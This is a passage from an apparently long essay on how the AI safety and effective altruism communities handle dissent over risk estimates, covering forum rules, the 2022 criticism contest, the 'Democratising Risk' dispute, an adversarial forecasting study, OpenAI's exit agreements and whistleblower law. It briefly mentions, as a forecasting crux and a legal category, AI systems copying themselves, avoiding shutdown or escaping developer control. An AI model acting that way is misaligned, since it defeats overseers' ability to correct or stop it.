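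Other rules make dissent harder. LessWrong's moderators review a new user's first contributions, and the site automatically restricts people whose recent posts and comments have a negative total score. At the stricter levels, they can comment only once a day or less. This is a sensible way to deal with someone who keeps writing nonsense, but it also restricts someone with a good but unpopular argument. If ten people object in one evening, she can answer only one, and the other nine may think she has no answer. Established LessWrong authors can also delete comments on their own posts, so a critic who replies directly to a well-known writer depends partly on his tolerance. She can avoid this by writing her own post.

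Only members can post or comment directly on the Alignment Forum. Other people can discuss the same posts on LessWrong, but their comments appear on the Alignment Forum only if an authorized person promotes them.

A dissenter who fears for her career can use a pseudonym on LessWrong or the EA Forum, and votes are anonymous too. When one user tried to work out who was behind a critical account, EA Forum moderators reminded people that revealing identities was against the rules and asked him to stay out of those discussions. But readers cannot tell how much experience a pseudonymous critic has. Some critics use their names and disguise the criticism instead. "Doing EA Better" reported that people pretend to be ignorant or very deferential, and ask questions that imply an objection they don't dare to state.

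### When people enjoy arguing

In his 1970 book, Hirschman treated voice as a burden that members accept to get a better result. He changed his mind after the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State University shootings in the spring of 1970, when students who could have stayed at home rushed to protest. In a 1974 essay, he suggested that people sometimes want to take part in public argument for its own sake. Nobody knows how much protest it will take to change a policy, but citizens can be certain that they took part. He thought joining a movement for a good policy could be "the next best thing to having that policy".

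He therefore expected more voice wherever the public interest is at stake. If a firm's food tastes worse, customers buy another brand, but if it endangers their health, they complain. He also expected voice to be especially useful when neither the buyer nor the seller knows how to provide what the buyer wants. A patient with a vague complaint should probably help her doctor find the cause instead of switching doctors at the first disappointment. Both conditions apply to AI safety, because the danger is public and nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe.

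A researcher who enjoys arguing will argue even if her managers ignore her. Joan, who had no job offer, stayed silent because arguing would have lowered her payoff in the game by 0.3 and the managers would have ignored her. If she instead gains 0.1 from the argument itself, she argues and stays, because silence would give her 0. The managers still ignore her because they know she won't leave. A community of people like Joan would debate a great deal, and an outsider could easily mistake the debate for influence.

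In *Effective Voice*, Frey and Schneider (2020) distinguished "affective voice", speech that expresses feelings or tries to persuade, as in a debate, from "effective voice", which has a binding result under known rules, as in a vote. They thought that online communities offer plenty of affective voice but little effective voice, since administrators can usually silence or remove users as they please. They regarded the two kinds as complementary and neither as superior.

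Karma votes are binding, but they only move a post up or down a page. Giving a sceptical essay 300 points does not oblige Coefficient Giving to change a grant or Anthropic to change its plans. The EA Forum has occasionally given users more power, for instance by letting them vote in 2023 on how to divide a small donation fund among charities.

A group can also invite a critic to speak so often that he loses his influence. Hirschman's example was the doubters in President Johnson's government, as described by James Thomson, a former official there. When George Ball, a senior diplomat, began to express doubts about the Vietnam War, his colleagues encouraged him to be their devil's advocate. Ball could feel that he had done his duty, his colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side, and the bombing continued. According to Thomson, Johnson greeted another doubter with "Well, here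 comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

Hirschman saw that the role of official dissenter makes a doubter predictable. The doubter's colleagues know what he will say and can discount it in advance. Joan did the opposite, calling every threat serious to protect her reputation, but she was also predictable, so her director learned nothing from her. Everyone also knows that the official dissenter intends to stay, so he has given up the threat of leaving, which might have made them listen.

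### The 2022 criticism contest

Effective altruists have paid people to criticise their movement. *Announcing a contest: EA Criticism and Red Teaming* offered $100,000 for criticism of the movement's ideas and organisations, with entries due by 1 September 2022. ("Red teaming" means attacking a plan to find its weaknesses.) The judges received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to the best 31.

Alex Bates won the largest award, $25,000, for two posts on how GiveWell, which recommends charities, calculates cost-effectiveness. He rebuilt its model, found minor errors and showed how to handle uncertainty better. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of Ajeya Cotra's long forecast of AI timelines. She questioned whether the AI designs of 2022 could ever scale up to human-level intelligence. Lukas Gloor also won $20,000, for a new approach to population ethics. Seven entries received $5,000 each,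 and twenty received $1,000 each.

None of the ten largest awards went to an argument mainly about whether the field's risk estimates were too high or too low. Lin's argument came closest, since people who expect powerful AI later usually expect less danger from it this century.

The average entry earned about $350, which is poor pay for an essay that may have taken weeks. Some entrants probably hoped for a large prize or a better reputation. But the total of 341 entries is easier to explain if many people wanted to voice their criticisms anyway, as Hirschman's later essay would lead us to expect.

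Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent rationalist blogger, entered a criticism of the contest itself. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* he praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all, then told readers to check the announcement for signs of what the judges would not reward. He listed 21 assumptions he thought the movement took for granted. Many of the judges disagreed with him, but they gave him $1,000. Judges normally withdrew from judging criticism of their own organisations, but they all had a conflict of interest here, so withdrawing was impractical.

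Mowshowitz's worry resembles the complaint in "Doing EA Better" that the movement welcomes shallow criticism and resists deep criticism. The prizes only partly support this complaint. Bates improved a method that effective altruists already admired, but Gloor proposed rebuilding a branch of ethics that many of them rely on. One judge suspected that the deepest entries were also the least specific about what to do, because laying new foundations takes a lot of work and drawing practical conclusions from them takes even more. If so, a contest that rewards useful suggestions will tend to favour shallow criticism even if the judges aren't trying to protect themselves.

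Some entries had an effect. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant argued that GiveWell had ignored how the benefits of deworming children fade over time. GiveWell agreed that it should take more account of this, and said that doing so earlier would have led it to send between $2 million and $8 million elsewhere. The three won only $1,000, but they had found a specific mistake in a calculation GiveWell uses to allocate money, and GiveWell could check it. Someone who thinks a p(doom) of 25 per cent is too high can rarely point to such a mistake.

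Elizabeth Van Nostrand also won $1,000, for warning that the movement's vegans neglected the health risks of their diet. One judge, a vegan for ten years, wrote in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that she had persuaded him that the messaging was wrong and had plausibly done some harm. But Van Nostrand wanted people to change their behavior, and she left effective altruism in 2024 because she thought her warnings had achieved nothing.

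Another entry concerned the movement's dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried. Its pseudonymous author argued that effective altruists had a conflict of interest when they praised him or his business, and had done little to disclose it. The entry won nothing, although one judge listed it as worth reading and agreed that relying on so few donors was risky. FTX collapsed weeks later. The author had not predicted the fraud, and better disclosure might not have exposed it. The contest still gave the judges a timely warning, but they had no procedure for acting on it.

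The judge whom Van Nostrand persuaded had read 170 of the entries. He found dozens of new points but said that most people made the same ones, some of which dated from 2011. He suggested that the movement might be ignoring its critics, the critics might not be reading each other, or there might be only a few obvious things to say. He announced an "EA Bug Tracker" to keep valid criticisms in view and help find out which explanation was right. He also complained that academics were still attacking the effective altruism of 2015. Repeated criticism creates the official dissenter's problem on a larger scale, since a reader who has seen an objection every year since 2011 will probably skip it, even if nobody has answered it.

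Michael Nielsen, who won $5,000 in a criticism contest, described a habit he called "EA judo". When an outsider makes a valid criticism, effective altruists reply that the critic has shown them how to do more good and so strengthened the case for effective altruism. The reply is often sincere and sometimes correct. It also lets people thank a critic without asking whether she has shown that they should stop what they are doing.

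The judge with the 170 entries was more hopeful about deep criticism. He thought that it has no effect on the day someone reads it, but makes her notice a problem a little sooner the next time it comes up, and that after about three years she thinks very differently and no longer remembers the post. This kind of influence is almost impossible to verify, because readers wouldn't mention the post whether or not it had changed their minds.

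He also noticed that people who merely disagreed with something, or wanted to improve it, presented their ideas as Criticism with a capital C to suit the contest, and so seemed more hostile than they were. A researcher who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 8 per cent instead of 12 may persuade more people if she doesn't call herself a critic.

### "Democratising Risk"

The best-known dispute over how effective altruists treat criticism began in December 2021, when Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a paper attacking the way researchers study human extinction. They were criticising their own field, as Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

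Cremer and Kemp argued that the field relied on what they called the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of three beliefs. The first is transhumanism, which holds that exploring ways of life beyond the human is valuable. The second is total utilitarianism, which holds that we should seek the greatest total well-being, however many beings share it. The third is strong longtermism, which holds that in some situations we must choose whatever is best for the very distant future. Few people hold all three. Cremer and Kemp cited a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism.

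These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definitions of existential risk include a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By these definitions, a nuclear war that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe, and so is a future in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp doubted that most people would put the two in the same category. They wanted researchers to study human extinction separately from the question of what makes a future valuable. They also wanted a wider range of researchers, better methods of risk assessment, and a democratic say for the public in policies that affect everyone.

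Their objection to the definition of "existential catastrophe" affects what a p(doom) estimate means, though they did not offer a higher or lower estimate themselves. A researcher who puts the chance of such a catastrophe from AI at 20 per cent may be including futures that other people would find pleasant. Someone who rejects the definition can therefore dispute her number without disagreeing about what AI will do.

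In an EA Forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described how she and Kemp came to publish the paper. She said that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. The published text was the 28th version. More than twenty people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because she and Kemp expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers were helpful, including some who disagreed. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, mainly because they feared it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. Some of the same people assured her that the community welcomed criticism. Several effective altruists thanked her privately but asked her not to mention their names.

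Cremer said she did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. The funders who replied said the fears were unfounded. Someone at Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted it would be displeased did not speak for it, and that he was glad the paper had come out. The head of EA Funds, which makes smaller grants, said he would like to fund criticism of ideas popular in the movement. William MacAskill said he was sorry for what Cremer and her co-author had been through and invited people to ask him for money to do critical work.

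If the funders meant what they said, the senior scholars had tried to suppress a paper to please people who did not want it suppressed, as Prendergast's model of yes-men would predict. The funders gave this reassurance only after publication, and could not have given it if Cremer had followed the advice to keep quiet.

Many of the hundreds of comments were about the paper's quality. One critic thought that Cremer and Kemp had tried to cover too much, had asserted claims they should have argued for, and had ignored obvious replies. In his view, these faults explained most of the hostility. He also asked what "tried to prevent" meant, and whether any funder had threatened anyone. These were fair questions, because a reviewer who says "please don't publish this yet" may be protecting a funder or a friend's reputation, or trying to save readers' time.

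The same critic then said that funders had a duty to limit the reach of wrong and harmful arguments. Other readers objected strongly. One, who seemed unconvinced that dissent was unsafe, said he would take Cremer and Kemp's complaint more seriously if many people in the movement shared the critic's view.

Cremer wanted effective voice in Frey and Schneider's sense. Her post called for protection for whistleblowers, open records of funding decisions, less reliance on a few billionaires, and bottom-up control over how the movement distributes its money. She later listed possible reforms, separating those she was sure enough about to want someone working on them full-time from those that needed more study. In her 2023 essay *How effective altruists ignored risk*, written after FTX collapsed, she recalled that disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting".

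After FTX collapsed, MacAskill said he had been wrong to give such reforms a low priority. Cremer, posting on the EA Forum as CarlaZoeC, replied that he was not the only one at fault, but that he could easily have delegated the work and made sure something happened. She was annoyed that people had reconsidered only after FTX failed. She added that she no longer spent time on the forum and had answered only because someone told her about the discussion.

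The main reply to Cremer's proposals was about ownership. Critiques of EA (2023), a podcast that interviewed her, linked to a later post opposing some of her reforms, "The EA community does not own its donors' money". The objection is serious because Dustin Moskovitz can give his fortune to whomever he likes, and if a binding vote of effective altruists went against him, he could give elsewhere. Members would have a better chance of getting a binding say over shared organisations, conferences or small funds. Cremer could also have had transparency and protection for whistleblowers without taking control of anyone's money.

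People still disagree about what her case shows. In a later debate on the forum, a researcher who considered the movement unusually open to criticism asked for other examples of critics who had suffered serious consequences. The contributors to "Doing EA Better" answered that fear stops people from publishing, so there would be few examples. Both points are reasonable, but a lack of examples is consistent with either. Her case does show that two junior researchers could publish a deep criticism under their own names and receive a long public hearing, and that at least one of them did not think it worth repeating.

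### Do arguments change estimates?

A dissenter might accept all this trouble if good arguments eventually changed people's estimates. The most careful test so far suggests that such arguments change estimates very little, at least among people who already know the subject. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this test, for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. The eleven who were worried about AI were all experts in relevant fields, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

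In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking online and by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's mind, and concentrated on those that would have an answer by 2030.

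| Median chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The discussions may not have caused even this small change, because many participants gave other reasons for changing their estimates.

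The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, and they agreed on more than the table suggests. Both gave a chance of about 90 per cent that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics a 30 per cent chance, that AI would cause a disaster such as extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years.

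The two groups disagreed mainly about how soon this could happen. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected AI to take far longer to surpass humans at everything. They also thought that AI systems were less likely to develop lethal goals, that killing every human would be harder, and that society was more likely to respond to the danger in time.

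Rosenberg and colleagues traced some of these differences to each side's starting point. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The worried participants also trusted long chains of theoretical argument more than the sceptics did. Koçak and colleagues found weak signs of the same difference on the Lex Fridman podcast, where guests used an average of 5.85 premises to support a pessimistic conclusion about AI and 5.47 to support an optimistic one.

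One reader of the results suggested that the worried group had to rely on theory, as anyone predicting something unprecedented must, while a sceptic can just point out that it has never happened. Another reader replied that this was probably the explanation, but that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that one that doesn't persuade clever people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough. The same reader suspected AI safety people of bias, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right about the danger, whereas the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates.

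The small movement could reflect stubbornness, since people tend to defend what they have already said. For both sides, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could mean that they were following the crowd, but it could also be sensible, because a forecaster who hears that ten people she trusts have changed their estimates has good reason to suspect that they learned something.

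But the two groups might have moved this little even if everyone was honest. In "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who share starting assumptions cannot knowingly hold different probabilities for the same event. Each would treat the other's estimate as evidence and revise their own until the two matched. The theorem doesn't apply to people who start from different assumptions, as these groups did. A sceptic can learn over eight weeks of conversation why someone else expects AI to behave like an invading species without finding a reason to expect it herself.

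In that case only events can bring the two sides together, and they may do so slowly. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even a good crux can be expected to narrow the gap only slightly, as an invented example shows. A worried forecaster who puts the risk at 25 per cent would go up to 27 if the testers found such abilities and down to 22 if they did not. A sceptic at 0.1 per cent would go up to 0.3 or down to 0.05. A positive finding would widen the gap from 24.9 to 26.7 percentage points, and a negative one would narrow it to about 22. If the chance of a positive finding is 40 per cent, they can expect the gap to shrink by about one point. For one of the best real cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated an expected reduction of 1.2 points out of 22.7.

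If testers find dangerous abilities, an honest sceptic who said this would triple her estimate should triple it, while a stubborn one will say the test was flawed. Most of the questions have a deadline of 2030, so it is too early to know whether honest or stubborn forecasters were more common.

Contests and adversarial collaborations seem to change minds only slightly. According to Open Philanthropy, a judge of the AI Worldviews Contest told a reader that the winning essays had not moved the judges' views "a ton". In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but many better understood when each side was right. One said that people do not change their minds much and "just open them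 a little wider". Nobody who had abandoned a project answered, so the overall record is probably worse.

People who are new to the subject are easier to persuade. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and then a physicist put objections to him in a longer conversation. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks this down by how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

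Ten experts are too few to support a strong conclusion, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The newcomers may also have been reacting to a confident speaker, and nobody asked them again a month later. But if the pattern holds on the forums, a dissenter who argues with Yudkowsky or Christiano for a week is unlikely to change either man's estimate. She has a better chance of persuading students who read the exchange without commenting, though she will probably never find out whether she did.

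## What can those who stay learn from a departure?

When a researcher disputes a risk estimate on a forum, her colleagues can read her reasons. If she resigns without explaining why, they have to guess whether she left over the estimate or because of pay, exhaustion or a quarrel.

Klein (1980), in *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, applied Hirschman's ideas to health care and argued that leaving is especially hard to interpret where people buy a package. A patient may like his surgeon and hate the waiting room. If he moves to another hospital, the managers of the first cannot tell which one made him leave. A research job is also a package of salary, colleagues, city and the employer's view of AI risk.

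Klein also imagined a city with three health care providers, each bad at something different. In one family, the father worries about his heart, the mother is pregnant and the child has asthma, so whichever provider they choose, one of them gets poor care. If many such families keep switching in search of something better, each provider gains about as many customers as it loses and has no reason to improve. Research organisations can exchange dissatisfied staff in the same way. The head of a research group has no sales figures to watch and sees only a vacancy, which a new recruit may fill within a month.

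### How much one resignation reveals

Suppose an organisation has 100 researchers, and 20 of them think the risk from AI is clearly lower than their colleagues do. Each year 15 per cent of these dissenters leave, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Some leavers publish a low risk estimate as they go. In a year, 5 per cent of all the dissenters do this. So do 0.1 per cent of the others, perhaps to please a new employer.

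| What happens in an average year | Dissenters (of 20) | Others (of 80) | Chance that such a leaver is a dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves, for any reason | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Leaves and publishes a low estimate | 1 | 0.08 | 93% |
| Leaves without publishing one | 2 | 7.92 | 20% |

Before anyone resigns, a researcher chosen at random has a 20 per cent chance of being a dissenter. If Maria's colleagues know only that she has resigned, they should raise this to 27 per cent, because 3 of the year's 11 leavers are dissenters. If she publishes a low estimate, they should raise it to 93 per cent.

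If they know that she has left and published nothing, their estimate of the chance that she dissented is back at 20 per cent. Excluding people who publish, 10 per cent of dissenters and 9.9 per cent of the others leave each year, so a quiet departure is almost no evidence of dissent. Counting departures hardly helps either. If the number of dissenters doubled to 40, the expected number of leavers would rise only from 11 to 12, and the total typically varies by about three from year to year by chance.

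The rates are invented, and colleagues could infer more from a resignation if dissenters were much quicker to leave. If 40 per cent of dissenters left each year, a resignation alone would raise the chance that the person leaving was a dissenter to 50 per cent. Dissenters who think the risk is higher should also be easier to recognise, because they probably leave more publicly.

Even at 93 per cent, Maria's colleagues have learned only what she believes, not whether she is right. If they already knew that a fifth of the staff had low estimates, learning that Maria was in that group gives them no new evidence about AI. They need her reasons for that. If she writes that a key experiment gave a different result when she repeated it, they can repeat it too.

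### Why leavers say so little

Klein pointed out that someone who has left gains nothing from improvements that benefit only those who remain, and has even less reason to complain if others are already doing so. He thought a person who cares about the public interest might still speak up.

Speaking up can also hurt the departing researcher. The AI safety field is small, so the manager she criticises may be asked for a reference by her next employer, or may review her next grant application. Many of her colleagues may be her friends, and it is awkward to tell them in a farewell email that they are wasting their careers. It is easier to write that she is excited about a new opportunity, which is often true.

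Even a dismissal can be hard to interpret. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. Her former colleagues cannot tell from the dismissal alone whether objecting is dangerous, but some may keep quiet to avoid the risk.

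### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 it emerged that many people who had left OpenAI were contractually barred from criticizing the company. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, had just resigned. Leike explained his reasons publicly, but Windows Central's *ChatGPT-4o may have 5 new voices* noted that little was known about why others had left.

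Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. She wrote that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (the shares they had already earned), which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity that Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign at nearly $2 million.

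OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a post that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). He accepted responsibility and called himself "genuinely embarrassed" (Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. Altman had signed them, though that does not prove he had read the details.

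On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed the agreement. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. It did not release those to whom it had made the same promise in return.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had used such terms. In July 2024 one of its co-founders confirmed on LessWrong that some of its severance agreements had included a promise not to criticise the company. He said Anthropic was removing the clause and would not enforce it against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

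A secret agreement is worse for the people who stay than one they know about. If a contract silenced every leaver in the organisation of 100, all 11 departures would be quiet, and 27 per cent of the leavers would be dissenters. Colleagues who didn't know about the contract would estimate 20 per cent, because they would assume that any dissenter with something to say would have said it. The error is small with these numbers, but colleagues would also miss the one published argument a year that they could have examined.

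### What the law protects

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report lawbreaking, did not help much because many of the risks the signers feared were not yet illegal.

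California dealt with part of this complaint in Senate Bill 53, which its governor signed in September 2025. The law applies from 1 January 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). It forbids developers of the largest models to make or enforce a contract that stops a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

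The protection is narrow. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that courts may have to decide who they are. If the danger is not illegal, these employees are protected in reporting it only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is very little for a company with revenue of more than $500 million, though the employee can also sue for damages.

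Contractors do not qualify for the whistleblower protections in California's AI safety law, although a panel the governor convened had recommended including them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed their removal among the changes to the bill, and San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes bargaining with industry in the last weeks before the bill passed.

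One part of the law could support voice inside a company. It requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, send them monthly updates on their reports, and inform the board every quarter. A researcher who uses this channel can find out how the company is responding to her concern before she decides whether to resign.

SB 53 does little for a researcher who leaves and wants to explain why to the rest of the field. It does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. It also offers almost nothing to someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than her colleagues believe, since she has no danger to report. Any employee may report materially false statements by her company about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would normally cover an honest disagreement over p(doom).

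A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* presents it as a response to the chilling effect of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. The bill would explicitly cover former employees and contractors and protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, but The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that it remained pending.

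### Can colleagues trust a public explanation?

The few people who explain their resignations publicly are not typical of those who leave. They can usually risk offending a former employer, and they feel strongly enough to put up with the publicity. Someone who writes about her resignation for strangers also wants to persuade them, so she may describe her fears for humanity at length and not mention that she disliked her manager.

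Klein's example of someone who leaves and then complains was a patient who sues for malpractice. He cited a study that found little correlation between the number of suits against a hospital and the available measures of its quality. The number of angry resignation letters from an AI company may be just as poor a guide to how recklessly it behaves.

Colleagues can still test whether a particular leaver is sincere. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose a fortune for the right to criticise OpenAI, so he very probably meant what he said. Leavers are also more likely to be sincere if they held the same view before they had anything to gain from it, as Barnett did.

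People who stay at a company can sometimes confirm what a departing colleague says about it. After Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, outsiders could be more confident that the fear existed inside Anthropic. They still could not tell from this whether the fear was justified, since both men could be sincere and wrong.

### Stated and actual reasons

Many employers hold exit interviews to find out why people leave, but the answers are often bland. Brody's *Why are the employees leaving?* describes a large company that kept losing good people from two entry-level jobs. In exit interviews, they typically said they wanted better opportunities, more money or more time with their families. About a quarter of the leavers were non-white and more than half were women, so the personnel department suspected discrimination, but their answers could neither confirm nor rule it out. Brody worked for a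 market research firm, which had an interest in finding ordinary exit interviews inadequate.

In "A Study of Exit Interviews" (1985), Zarandona and Camuso found that 38 per cent of leavers blamed pay and benefits when they left, and only 4 per cent blamed their supervisors. Eighteen months later, 12 per cent blamed pay and benefits and 24 per cent blamed their supervisors. The later answers were probably franker, because the leavers depended less on their old bosses for a reference. But memories also change, and someone whose new job pays no better may come to believe that she didn't leave her old one for the money.

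Even frank answers from people who leave can mislead if nobody questions those who stay. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* compared two ways of studying resignations among the same hospital nurses over one year. In exit interviews, which had no comparison group, nurses who had resigned gave their main reasons in their own words. In a panel study, researchers compared nurses who resigned with nurses who remained, and tried to predict who would go. If 40 per cent of departing nurses complain about night shifts, that doesn't show that the shifts caused them to leave, because 40 per cent of the remaining nurses may dislike them just as much. Likewise, if a quarter of departing AI safety researchers had low risk estimates, that would do little to explain why they left if a quarter of their remaining colleagues had them too.

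There may also be no single reason for a departure. Tellez surveyed 107 employees who were about to leave an organisation, to test a theory that people decide to leave by one of five mental pathways. On some pathways a sudden event, such as a job offer, prompts the decision, while on others dissatisfaction builds up slowly. A researcher might doubt her colleagues' risk estimates for three years and resign in the week a recruiter calls. She could truthfully say that she left for the new job, but she might not have answered the call before her doubts built up.

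### What a useful survey of leavers would ask

A standard exit form covers pay, family and management, so it would not reveal a disagreement about AI risk. It would be better for the organisers to ask each leaver how probable she thinks a named outcome is by a named date, such as human extinction caused by AI before 2100, giving both her independent impression and her overall belief. They would also ask which argument had influenced her most. They would have to ask everyone the same questions on joining and once a year afterwards, to compare leavers with those who stayed.

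Those who stay should probably interview leavers more than once. Tellez criticised earlier studies for interviewing people only after they had left. AAMC's *Faculty Exit Interview*, a guide for medical schools, recommends interviewing people while they are still engaged with the organisation. It also mentions evidence that a second meeting one to two months after they leave can bring out more.

Leavers would also need to trust the organisers. Daniel Feldman and Brian Klaas found in 1999 that people gave their reasons for leaving more accurately when the employer kept the answers confidential and used them only in aggregate. A small organisation can hardly promise this. If two people leave a team of twenty and the published results include a p(doom) of 1 per cent, their colleagues will guess whose it was. An outside body would have to collect the answers and pool them across many employers.

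The small number of leavers at each organisation is another reason to pool their answers. Ten organisations like the one with 100 researchers would have 110 leavers in a year, of whom 30 (27 per cent) would be dissenters, compared with 19 per cent of those who stayed. Even if everyone answered honestly, a survey would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference in one year, but with three years of similar data it would very probably find one. In practice, people who have left the field altogether would be the least likely to reply, although their answers would be the most useful.

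It is unclear whether anyone in AI safety surveys leavers about their risk estimates and compares the answers with those of people who stayed. Some organisations may ask leavers for their estimates and keep the answers private. The surveys by AI Impacts and the 2026 summit's organisers, and the studies of dropout from effective altruism, did not make this comparison. Palisade Research interviewed only a few former employees of AI companies.

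A researcher who wants to avoid a public quarrel could send her estimate and best argument to a former colleague she trusts, who could show both to the others without naming her.

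## What happened to dissenters in other sciences with a strong consensus?

In January 2005 the hurricane researcher Chris Landsea withdrew from work on the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. He told his colleagues far more than most people do when they leave, publishing an open letter that set out his scientific objections and attaching his correspondence with the panel's leaders. His colleagues therefore knew exactly what he disputed and could compare his claims with later storms and studies.

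A fair comparison has to include dissenters who were right, dissenters who were wrong, and some whose dispute is still open. People tend to remember the ones who were right, such as Alfred Wegener, whose idea of continental drift most geologists rejected for decades.

### Three departures in climate science

Kevin Trenberth, a lead author of the IPCC's 2007 report, asked Landsea to draft its section on Atlantic hurricanes. Soon afterwards, Trenberth took part in a press conference about the very active 2004 season, and news stories blamed the season on global warming. Landsea objected in *IPCC hurricane specialist resigns* that no research had found a reliable long-term rise in the number or strength of hurricanes. One recent study suggested that hurricane winds and rainfall might be about 5 per cent more intense by around 2080. Landsea thought Trenberth could no longer lead a neutral assessment,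 and he complained that the IPCC's leaders had dismissed his concerns.

Trenberth (2008), in *Kevin Trenberth On Developments Related To Landsea*, denied having blamed the season on warming and maintained that the speakers had called natural variability dominant. He added that Landsea had no position to resign from, because the lead authors had invited him only as one of the chapter's 66 contributing authors.

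Landsea had a formal way to argue from inside the IPCC. Susan Solomon, co-chair of the group responsible for the report, invited him to send in any relevant papers, offered him the chance to review the draft chapter, and promised that the report's authors would weigh all the published research (Solomon 2004, *Solomon response to Landsea, 9 December 2004*). Landsea left five weeks later. He gave up little by leaving, since he kept his job at the US weather agency.

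The IPCC finished its 2007 report without him and rated a human contribution to stronger storms "more likely than not". Its 2013 *Summary for Policymakers* lowered that rating. The next assessment partly reversed that change, according to WMO's *Regional trends in extreme events in the IPCC 2021 report*.

| IPCC report | Has intense tropical cyclone activity increased? | Have humans contributed? |
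|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Likely in some regions since 1970 | More likely than not |
| 2013 | Virtually certain in the North Atlantic since 1970, low confidence in changes over a century | Low confidence |
| 2021 | Likely a larger worldwide share of major storms over four decades | Natural variability alone cannot explain the change |

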